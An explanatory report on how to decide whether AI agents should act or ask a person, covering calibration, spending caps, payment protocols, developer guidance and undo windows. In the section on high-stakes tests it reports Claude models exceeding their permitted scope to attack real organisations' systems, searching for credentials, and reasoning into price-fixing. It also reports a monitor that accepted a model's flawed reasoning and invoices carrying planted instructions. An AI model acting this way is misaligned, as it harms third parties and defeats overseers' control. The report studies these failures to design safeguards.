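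*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. The gap depended on how hard the question was. The models were underconfident on easy questions, but when they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

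Those studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have similar problems. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, on tasks such as detecting harmful messages. The average gap between GPT-6-Luna's scores and the observed frequencies ranged from 0.10 on one dataset to 0.34 on another. These models judged other people's material, though, and an agent might be better or worse at judging its own actions.

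An agent's confidence may also be a poor guide early in a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models carry out long research tasks and state their confidence at every step. At the end, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60. The agents often switched to a new line of search, so their early confidence referred to one they later dropped. An agent may need to send a payment well before the end of its task. However, the study measured whether the whole task would fail, and a payment can be correct even if the rest of the task goes wrong.

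Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to match its stated confidence to how its attempts turned out. In a text-based household simulation, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

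DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a model on worked examples of the expected-cost calculation. When the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the model chose correctly between acting and asking almost every time. Without that figure, it made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and when an error cost four times as much as a question, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Its arithmetic was still right. As with the contracts, the weak point was the probability, which someone else can supply.

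### Measuring errors from logs

An operator can estimate each tool's error rate from records of past calls, without relying on the agent's confidence. Separate rates make sense because the tool affects how misleading that confidence is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This average rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of questions when they trained the model to use web search, and fell from 0.97 to 0.89 on mathematics problems when they trained it to run code.

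Logs can also reveal errors that the model cannot detect. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands that the coding agent Claude Code sent to a computer's command line in real use. Among commands containing code, special character sequences or long text, the software between the model and the command line altered 12.0% before they ran. Where it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time. A model's high confidence in the command it wrote could therefore be justified even when the wrong action runs.

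Counting error messages misses silent errors of this kind. *LiveClawBench* (2026), which counts errors by searching for keywords, describes its figure as a lower bound for this reason. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, draw the same distinction between malformed calls, which software catches, and well-formed calls with the wrong content, which simply run. To find such errors, someone has to check a sample of completed calls. If an accountant checks 500 payments and finds ten wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. If each question costs $1, the threshold for final transfers would then lie between about $28 and $100.

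A single error rate per tool can still mislead. Noorain and colleagues found that on six-step tasks, one small model made 57% of its calls correctly when all the earlier steps were right, but only 18% when it had to build on its own earlier results. An error rate measured on short tasks will therefore be too low for long ones. An operator also can't find the success rate of a whole task by multiplying the rates for its steps. In an example from Lin and colleagues, two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplication gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if the steps always succeed together and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. The error rate may also vary with the size of a payment. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice has an incentive to request a large payment, so the error rate for large payments could be well above the tool's average.

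Past results help even when the agent's confidence is somewhat informative. Messoudi and Mansar found that thresholds that took the models' scores at face value exceeded the target error rate in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for thresholds chosen by a statistical test on labelled examples. An agent's error rate also sets a minimum on how often it must ask. Kotte shows that if 24% of outputs are wrong and the operator will accept at most 10% among those that go through, the system has to hold back at least 15.6% of all outputs, however good its confidence scores are.

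A tool's average error rate can't show which of a hundred equal payments is wrong. But payments differ in size, and with the error rate fixed, the expected-loss rule becomes a limit on the amount. The operator can calculate that limit for each tool in advance and enforce it with a gate that reads the amount from the call. The decision to ask then no longer depends on the agent's assessment of its own reliability.

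## The view that operators should set hard limits

On this view, the operator should decide in advance how much an agent may spend, send or delete, and a gate outside the model should enforce those limits. The agent can still judge each action for itself, but if it judges wrongly, the limits cap the loss. Unlike limits derived from expected loss, these can be set without knowing how often a tool's calls are wrong.

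### Why the limit belongs outside the model

A gate with a $200 cap blocks any payment call over $200, whether the agent misread an invoice, believed a forged one or reasoned badly about a genuine one. The gate doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't change the result.

A cap also limits the loss without any estimate of the error probability p. If the cap is K and a mistaken payment has no other costs, the loss on one payment is at most K, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The expected loss is therefore at most p × K, which can't exceed K whatever the value of p. A $1,000 cap would stop agent B's rare $10,000 mistake from the earlier example, even if the logs contained no sign that it was coming.

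Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

Hard limits are also easy to audit. An auditor can read the rule, submit a $201 payment and see whether the gate blocks it. Testing a model's judgement takes many cases, and good results may not carry over to a new case. Approvals can also leave a record. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends logging each decision with the time and the reviewer's identity and reasons.

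All this assumes that the agent cannot get around the gate. If an agent with a capped payment tool also controls a web browser that is logged in to the company's bank, the cap covers only one of its two ways to pay. A cap at the card network works better here than a gate in front of the browser, because a click may not include a price but the network receives the amount of every charge to the card.

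### Kinds of limit

| Limit | How a gate enforces it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | Compares the amount in the call with a maximum | Many payments just below the maximum |
| Daily cap | Adds the amount to the day's running total | One mistake as large as the day's allowance |
| Approved recipients | Looks for the recipient on a list | A wrong amount sent to a listed recipient |
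| Record-count cap | Counts the records that a call would change | The deletion of one vital record |
| Rate limit | Counts recent calls | One very large action |
| Expiring budget | Subtracts each payment from a fixed sum until an end date | Waste of the whole sum before that date |
| Two-person approval | Waits until two people have approved | A mistake that both people miss |

A gate can check a per-transaction cap or a recipient from the call alone. For a daily cap, a rate limit or a budget, it needs a record of earlier calls. Suppose an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 daily allowance and requests two $100 payments at the same moment. If the gate checks both against the old total, it will approve both and the day's spending will reach $1,100. The gate has to add the first payment to the total before it checks the second.

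Record counts raise a different problem, because a command to delete every customer who has been inactive since March does not specify how many records it will delete. The gate must first search for the matching records and count them, or run the command provisionally and cancel it if it changes too many. Even an accurate count can mislead. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted a single storage volume, so a cap on the number of volumes would have allowed it. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* suggests a blunter policy that denies agents any tool able to change production resources (the live systems that customers use), which would stop such a call.

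Limits work best in combination. Suppose a hijacked agent can make irreversible payments of up to $200 each, at most ten an hour, from a 30-day budget of $5,000. It can spend $2,000 an hour and empty the budget in the third hour. With a daily cap of $1,000, the same theft would take five days, and an accountant who checks the payments every evening would find it after a loss of $1,000 instead of $5,000.

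Operators can require two people to approve changes to the spending limit instead of each payment. Dakota, a payments company with an early version of agent payments, ties each spending authorisation to one person and requires a second person to sign any change to it. An agent that has deceived one employee would therefore have to deceive another to get its limit raised.

For actions other than payments, AWS recommends sorting calls into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run with a notification to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The operator writes the tiers as rules that a gateway applies before each call runs. The gateway only enforces these rules, so someone still has to judge the stakes and decide which calls belong in which tier.

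### How agent payment systems carry limits

In most of these systems, the customer approves the limit and payment companies enforce it. AP2 has the most detailed public rules. In an example from its documentation, a customer wants a particular pair of limited-edition sneakers. The agent drafts an authorisation, called a mandate, that allows one pair from one named shop for at most $200 and expires after an hour. The customer reads the terms on a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, signs them, and can then leave. A mandate that has been signed but not yet used is called "open".

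When the agent finds the sneakers for $199, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own digital key. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop checks that the items match what the customer allowed. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the amount and the payee before it releases payment details. Both must use deterministic code for these checks, even if they run agents of their own. The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

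If the sneakers cost $201, the check fails and the wallet must return an error instead of the payment details. One type of error ends the attempt. Another, used when the wallet can't confirm that a purchase meets the terms, can bring the customer back to approve it directly.

AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign the open mandate after getting the customer's consent. The limit then depends on that company keeping its signing key away from the agent.

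AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets customers authorise repeated purchases. A customer could allow one purchase a month for a year, with a total budget of $1,000. All the payments together must stay within the budget, so someone has to keep a running total. FARIG, a gate that can check AP2 mandates, records budgets and frequency limits but does not yet enforce them.

A similar gap affects single-purchase mandates, which an agent might try to use for two purchases at once. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent to avoid this, but lets wallets and card networks choose whether to reject the second purchase. A customer who authorised one $200 purchase could lose $400 if the agent misbehaved and nobody else checked.

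Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's scheme for agents, gives each agent a token, a substitute for the card number that only that agent can use. According to Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, which describes a pilot, the agent must register what the customer wants before it can get payment details. The request must include a currency, an end time, evidence that the customer's identity was verified, and a "decline threshold", which, judging by its name, is the amount above which Visa should decline the purchase. The shop and quantity are optional.

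The agent can also ask to update the purchase if the customer's wishes change. A deceived agent could therefore try to raise its own threshold, unless every increase needs the customer's approval. Visa says that users authenticate whenever they instruct an agent to buy something, which would prevent this if an update counts as a new instruction.

According to *SoK*, a survey of agent payments by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens with delegated limits. The network authorises each payment separately. Zhang and colleagues consider this too cumbersome for agents that make many tiny payments, though it lets the network check each one.

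x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is used mainly for tiny payments. As *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an agent requests some data, the server replies with a price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request, without a person authorising the payment. Since the seller sets the price, any limit has to come from the buyer's wallet.

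Zhang and colleagues list three ways to limit an agent's blockchain payments. The owner can route the agent's actions through a program on the blockchain that allows only certain operations. The owner can also grant an allowance, and any transfer larger than what remains of it fails. The most flexible option is a programmable wallet, which checks each payment before it runs and can apply rate limits and running totals. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes software that combines the x402 payment protocol with a signed list of permitted tool calls and a spending cap for each task, so the operator can restrict what the agent does as well as what it spends.

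Whoever writes a limit also has to get the units right. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, yet its example gives "100.50". FluxaPay makes a wallet for agents, and a sample request in its *Mandates* sets a limit of 5,000,000 in USDC, a digital coin worth about a dollar. The figure is presumably in millionths of a coin, so the limit would be about $5. If a programmer misread either unit, the gate would work correctly but enforce the wrong limit.

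### A bank assistant with limits and a final confirmation

Ryt Bank in Malaysia has an assistant that lets customers make payments by typing a request or sending a picture of a bill. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assistant has more than 50,000 users and handles about 80,000 transactions a month.

When a customer asks to pay someone, one language model screens the message for malicious or unsupported requests and another identifies it as a payment. A third extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and purpose, and prompts the customer for anything missing. Ordinary software then checks that the fields make sense. The bank's payment system applies standard bank controls, including a balance check, transaction limits and screening for money laundering. Finally, the customer sees a summary and must approve, decline or edit it before any money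 moves.

Larger payments need stronger proof of identity. For transfers between people, the customer must pass an extra check, such as a fingerprint or password, if the transfer or the day's total exceeds RM250 (250 Malaysian ringgit, roughly $60). For payments to shops, only the size of each payment matters. A second RM200 transfer to a friend on the same day therefore requires the extra check, but a second RM200 payment to a shop does not. Regulators set these thresholds, so the bank can't loosen them to make the assistant more convenient.

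Chua and colleagues found invented or incorrect output in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's logs, mostly in answers to general questions. They credit the field checks, the screening model and the confirmation step with keeping such errors out of payments. They don't report how often customers declined or corrected a summary, so it is hard to know how much the confirmation step contributes. Confirming every transaction is little trouble for the bank's customers, who average fewer than two a month, but a company whose agent pays hundreds of invoices a day could not work this way.

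### Where limits fall short

Whoever sets a hard limit has to choose it before knowing the situations it will apply to. In the earlier example, the threshold for asking was $50 for final transfers and $450 for mostly recoverable payments. A single cap of $50 would hold up many harmless recoverable payments, while a single cap of $450 would let through final transfers that the agent should ask about. Separate caps for each payment method solve this problem, but an operator can't write one for every circumstance. The AP2 documentation gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. If good seats cost $1,005, the cap blocks a purchase that the customer might gladly make.

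The same cap allows the agent to spend $995 on terrible seats. Zhang and colleagues call this "misuse under valid authorization". An attacker who knows the cap can ask for less, and splitting a large payment into small ones may get around a per-transaction cap. A list of approved sellers and items limits the mistakes the agent can make, but it also gives the agent less to do. If a customer has already chosen the sneakers and the shop, the agent only has to wait for the right price.

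Many serious harms involve little or no spending, so a spending cap does not stop them. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger spends nothing. It could also cancel a firm's insurance policy for a $15 fee, which almost any cap would allow. In the loss formula, a spending cap limits the amount but not the recovery effort or the harm done before recovery. Bans on certain tools or recipients can prevent some of these losses, but they also prevent useful work with the same tools.

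Operators also have a reason to set limits too high. A customer notices a blocked purchase at once and may complain, but an overly generous cap causes no trouble until something goes wrong. The sample request in Visa's documentation has a placeholder decline threshold of $10,000. A developer who left it unchanged would give little protection to someone buying running shoes. In Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide*, written for the same Visa system, such a customer tells the agent, "My purchase limit is $150." How well a cap protects the customer depends on the number the system enforces, so it helps if the customer sees that number before approving it, as AP2 requires.

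### Limits outside, judgement inside

Supporters of hard limits can accept these objections, because they think a limit should bound the worst case and the agent's judgement should handle everything within it. AP2's security guidance makes this argument about an agent that an attacker has tricked into a poor purchase. The checks can't make the agent choose well, but they limit how much the customer can lose.

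Using the figures from the earlier example, an operator could let the agent make final transfers of up to $50 by itself, have it ask about those between $50 and $1,000, and block anything larger until someone raises the limit. Even if the agent's judgement fails completely and it never asks, the principal can lose no more than $1,000 per payment. A daily cap would limit the total loss. The operator can base both figures on how much the principal could afford to lose, as a fixed sum or a share of its wealth.

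This reply is convincing for money, because a cap can prevent the largest losses while allowing most ordinary payments. It is weaker for messages and deletions. For example, a bakery's agent needs to email customers, and a numeric limit can't distinguish a harmless email from one that reveals their addresses. The operator can cap the number of recipients and block attachments, but much of the protection has to come from judgement about the content.

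### When the limit is missing or plainly too high

A limit sets the most that an agent may do, but an amount below it may still be a mistake, and a missing limit does not mean that the principal would accept a loss of any size. An agent should therefore look first for a figure in the principal's own instructions. If a customer asks for shoes under $150 and the operator's limit is $10,000, the agent should treat $150 as the limit.

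Without such a figure, the agent should compare the amount with what the task normally involves. Suppose a bakery's invoicing agent has a cap of $10,000 and usually pays the flour supplier about $840. If an invoice arrives for $8,400, the agent should ask before paying, even though the cap allows it. It should also tell the operator that the cap is more than ten times the usual bill, so that someone can lower it. If there is no cap, the agent can ask for one that covers the whole task, so that the principal doesn't have to answer a question about every payment.

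The answer has to come from the principal or the operator. A line on the invoice saying the bakery has approved larger payments is not an approval, since anyone could have written it. If nobody replies, the agent should do whatever it can without committing the money, such as preparing the payment for someone to release later. AWS similarly recommends that unanswered approval requests go to another reviewer or fall back to a safe default after a set time, so that the agent doesn't get stuck. The gate can't trigger any of this, because $8,400 is within its limit, so the agent has to recognise that the amount is wrong for flour.

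## The view that the model should judge the stakes itself

An agent that questions an $8,400 flour bill, even though it is under the agent's $10,000 cap, is judging the stakes for itself. Supporters of trained judgement want agents to use this ability to decide how cautious to be, whichever tool they are using.

### Harms with no field to cap

Suppose a couple ask an agent to free some space on their computer, and it proposes to delete a folder of their wedding photographs. The deletion is harmless if the photographs are also on a backup disk, but nobody can replace them if the folder holds the only copies. The operator who wrote the agent's rules could not have known about the folder, but the agent can look for other copies before it acts.

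Many harms also don't show up in anything a gate can measure. A bakery's agent that answers email could promise a cake for a day when the bakery is closed, or mention a surprise party to the person it is for. Each message goes to one recipient, costs nothing and has no attachment, so limits on recipients, spending and attachments wouldn't stop it. Recognizing the harm requires understanding the message, and often only the model can do that.

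The rival views also depend on this kind of understanding, since someone has to assign a number to each harm or sort actions into tiers. If nobody has done so in advance, the model has to judge the stakes when the case comes up.

Anthropic made a general version of this argument in January 2026, when it announced a new constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it uses to train them. The previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company now thinks models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it to situations nobody anticipated. It accepts that specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few absolute ones, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

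OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a similar reason for the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. As models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

### How developers' guidance treats size

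In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how severe and how reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. Harm from larger actions tends to be more severe and to affect more people, so this guidance scales caution with size. But it sets no thresholds and leaves Claude to decide how much harm justifies a pause.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also works from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a user's copy from early 2026, requires the agent to consider "the reversibility and blast radius of actions". The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but by default it should check with the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems. The stated reason is that pausing does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a great deal. This reasoning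 compares c with L from the expected-loss rule but omits p, the probability that the action is wrong.

The prompt's examples sort actions by type, such as deleting files, dropping database tables and sending messages, and give no amounts. Deleting one file and deleting ten thousand fall under the same example, so the agent has to judge for itself how large a blast radius matters. Other instructions depend on the situation, such as not using a destructive action to get past an obstacle and investigating unfamiliar files before deleting them. The PocketOS agent did the opposite when it deleted a volume to fix a credential mismatch.

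elliotmilco reports in *Proceed Without Asking* that Claude Code adds a looser instruction under some settings. The agent is to assume that the user can't answer questions, proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. The instruction doesn't take size into account, so the agent could make a reversible edit to fifty thousand records without asking. elliotmilco, who was available to answer questions, countered it with an instruction that reversibility alone does not entitle the agent to proceed.

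Anthropic has since cut the system prompt by 80% for its newest models, while older ones keep the full version. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two team members, Wu and Shihipar, who now prefer to give the model context rather than prohibitions. Wu described an instruction to test every change to what users see. Because this made no sense for trivial edits, the team limited it to "larger changes", but Wu then asked what counts as a large change. An instruction to be careful with large payments is vague in the same way, a problem that a gate avoids by setting a numerical threshold.

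OpenAI's guidance concentrates on side effects, the effects of an action other than the one the user wanted. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had the model reason about which actions depend most on assumptions about the user's intent, which are the actions with a high p, and ask where appropriate. It also recommended controlling side effects to reduce the impact of errors, which lowers L.

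Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the October 2026 version with its predecessor. Controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. A stricter rule at the Spec's highest level requires the model to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. This rule applies equally to trivial and ruinous side effects. The size of an action matters under the broader value of minimising harm, which includes accounting for the action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A larger payment usually has larger consequences, but the principle does not specify how much more careful the model should be.

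Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all of an action's effects. An angry email, for example, does its harm through the effect the user asked for. The Spec deals with that case separately. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made.

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models may not fully follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

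### What tests of high-stakes actions measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cybersecurity incidents. It also cites behaviour from earlier system cards, the reports of test results that developers publish with new models. Claude Fable 5, for instance, reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' credentials. Neither finding prepared Anthropic for the four incidents, which it considers more serious.

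Anthropic has since added pre-release tests of such behaviour, including a security exercise that a model can complete only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was a simulation. This was true, so the rate may overstate the danger to real systems.

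These scores count how often a model takes a harmful step, but they don't show whether it would do so less often if more people could be hurt. Testing that would require repeating the exercise with different amounts of harm at stake, just as some experiments on agents vary the sums of money involved.

### Judging the stakes from a false premise

The four incidents show how a model's judgement can fail when it is wrong about the consequences of its actions. In each, a Claude model working on a security exercise had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the model acted against real organisations' systems.

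If those systems had been simulations, the loss would have been close to zero and the expected-loss rule would have allowed almost anything. In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe the systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about it.

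The clearest evidence comes from a test in which researchers showed each tool result that Mythos 5 had received, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the original exercise, the model clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its steps. In 72% it treated the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it ignored whether they were real. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

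Better evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. The researchers replayed runs from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the signs. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated target.

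In one replay, the researchers asked how likely it was that the target was real, and Mythos 5 gave a figure of 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Even these estimates should have made it stop. If asking a question costs $1, the expected-loss rule requires asking whenever the loss would exceed $1 / 0.05 = $20, and at 1% the threshold is only $100. In all cases where the model had stated some chance of harm, it retracted the statement 56% of the time when challenged, and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

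OpenAI's rule on side effects would help here if a model followed it, because the agent would not have to decide whether the systems were real. But an agent can also misjudge what it is allowed to do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

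### Whether an operator can rely on judgement

Judgement is harder to audit than a cap, even after the fact. Anthropic had the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, questioned the model at many points and examined its internal activity, but still could not establish what the model had believed. Claude Code's instructions also differ between models and settings, so a good result under one configuration may not hold under another.

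The same model can also judge the same situation differently on another run, so one good decision is weak evidence that its judgement is reliable. In one incident, an unreleased Anthropic model recognised a real company's name and stopped. When researchers replayed the record from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Another worry is that a model can be persuaded to drop its caution, including by its own arguments. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When this was the last thing in its context, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. The figure fell to 55% when the model had taken one more turn after the reminder, and to 40% after three. If a principal begins a long task with "ask me before spending much", the agent may therefore no longer follow that instruction by the time it reaches a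 payment.

In a later test on the record of the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors, a system that reviews what models write and do, also accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was a simulation and raised no alarm. This supports the case for a gate that doesn't take the agent's reasons as input.

Supporters of judgement can reply that these conditions were unusual. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and finds that biased reasoning has generally decreased across its released models. A better reply for supporters is that taking away the model's judgement would not protect the wedding photographs or the surprise party, because no rule covers them.

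An operator can keep much of this benefit by letting the model's judgement add caution but never remove it. In the incidents, the dangerous errors were the ones that led the model to continue. A bakery's agent could hold an $840 payment that looks odd, but it could not release a $12,000 payment on the grounds that the payment system was a test. The agent would ask some unnecessary questions. An email that no rule covers, though, has no gate to stop it if the model's judgement fails.

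Operators can also make it easier for an agent to stop. The unreleased model had gone looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. In replays, the researchers told the model it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. A payment agent could have a similar tool that returns an unfinished task to the principal with an explanation of what looked wrong.

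## How long an action stays undoable

An action that someone can undo today may be permanent next month. For 30 days, a Gmail user can restore a deleted message from the trash with a click. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company's engineers protect data, recommends keeping the data for a further period after the user empties the trash, so that support staff can still restore it on request. After that, an engineer has to spend hours recovering the message from a backup. Eventually no copy is left, and the user loses whatever the message was worth.

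An action also gets harder to undo between these jumps. Other records copy the damaged data or link to it, and later transactions build on it, so an old backup matches the current system less and less. A class such as R1 or R3 therefore describes an action only at a given moment.

### What closes each window

Gmail lets a sender take back an email for five seconds by default, which the user can extend to 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the sender has no way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Levine describes the feature as a button in Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends mail through a separate tool shouldn't assume it has even five seconds.

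Outlook can delete a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes a feature that removes messages from colleagues' mailboxes, by default even if they have read them, and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. By default, senders can recall messages up to a year old. Recall can't remove copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. It used to work only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced an extension to outside organisations, planned for August and September, but the receiving organisation must turn it on and list the sender's organisation as trusted.

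US regulations in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* require airlines to let customers either hold a fare without paying or cancel without penalty for at least 24 hours after booking. The rule covers only bookings made a week or more before departure, so an agent that books a flight for tomorrow may not be able to cancel it for free. Airlines can also choose to offer only the hold, so an agent that pays immediately may lose the chance to cancel without penalty.

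How long a payment can be reversed depends on the payment method and on what went wrong. Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, which carries many American payroll and bill payments. According to its *Reversals and Enforcement*, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, and the sender may use one only for listed errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. Even within that time, a reversal can fail if the recipient has spent the money. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns that the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it for insufficient funds.

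Cardholders have more time to dispute a charge. Under the US rules in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Billing error resolution*, a cardholder's notice must reach the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. Visa's limit is 120 days for fraud and for processing errors such as an incorrect amount, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* explained during the COVID-19 pandemic that if goods never arrive because the seller went bankrupt, the 120 days run from the expected delivery date but end no later than 540 days after the payment.

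These rights are little help when an agent chooses badly. The US rules on undelivered or unaccepted goods exclude disputes about the quality of goods the customer accepted. TinyFish, which makes web agents, points out that Visa has no dispute category for a product that matches its description but isn't what the customer would have picked. If an agent with permission to buy a chair picks an uncomfortable one, the customer has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

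Other payments have weaker protection. The US error rules for consumer electronic transfers exclude wire transfers, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. A confirmed blockchain payment normally has no recovery window because the network has no procedure for recalling it. The sender can only ask the recipient to return the money.

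Deleted cloud data disappears in stages. Google's *Data deletion on GCP* states that data on the company's cloud platform typically leaves active systems about two months after a deletion request and backups within 180 days. Google explains elsewhere that individual products can set their own recovery periods within that schedule. A copy may therefore still exist after the customer can no longer retrieve it.

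Git users often abandon a commit (a saved version of their code) and later want it back. They can usually find it in a log of where each branch has pointed, though this log doesn't include uncommitted changes. By default, Git keeps log entries for 90 days, but only 30 days for commits that the branch no longer contains. Once no entry refers to a commit, Git can delete it during a routine cleanup if it is more than two weeks old.

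When an action can be undone until a set time, an agent can look up that deadline and plan around it. But it usually can't see when a recipient forwards an email or withdraws a payment, so it shouldn't count on being able to take either one back later.

### Noticing the mistake in time

A recovery window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose that noticing takes an average time m, and that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light in each following minute. The chance that someone notices it within a window of length w is then

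chance of noticing in time = 1 − e^(−w/m)

where e is about 2.718. With a 24-hour window and an average delay of one day, w/m is 1 and the chance is 63%.

| Average delay before someone notices | 30-second window | 24-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 day | 0.03% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 0.003% | 9.5% | 95% |

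A 30-second window for unsending an email is almost useless unless someone checks the email at once. A principal who reviews the agent's work every evening would catch most mistaken flight bookings in time to cancel them, but hardly any misdirected emails in time to unsend them.

Halving the delay helps as much as doubling the window, because only the ratio of w to m matters. Suppose an agent books the wrong $300 flight, and the airline refunds nothing after 24 hours. The agent can't extend that deadline to 48 hours, but it can check the booking sooner. If it takes a day on average to notice the mistake, the expected loss is 37% of $300, or about $110. If it takes 12 hours on average, the expected loss falls to about $41.

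The agent also needs time to undo a mistake after noticing it. If it takes two hours to reach someone who can cancel the flight, the agent has to notice the mistake within 22 hours, and the chance of cancelling in time falls from 63% to 60%. The same delay would leave no time to undo an action with a 30-second window.

Real delays are less regular than this model assumes. In Google's experience, people report or detect most account hijackings and data integrity problems within 60 days, so the company sees little reason to keep deleted data for longer. But in a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Someone will quickly notice an empty database, but a program that deletes ten rows a minute can run unnoticed for weeks. Gmail's engineers therefore run automatic daily checks, which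 detect within 24 hours bugs that make stored data inconsistent.

### When undoing destroys later work

An action can also stop being undoable because someone else has built on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored the whole file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tried to remove only the agent's edit.

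| What the colleague did | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
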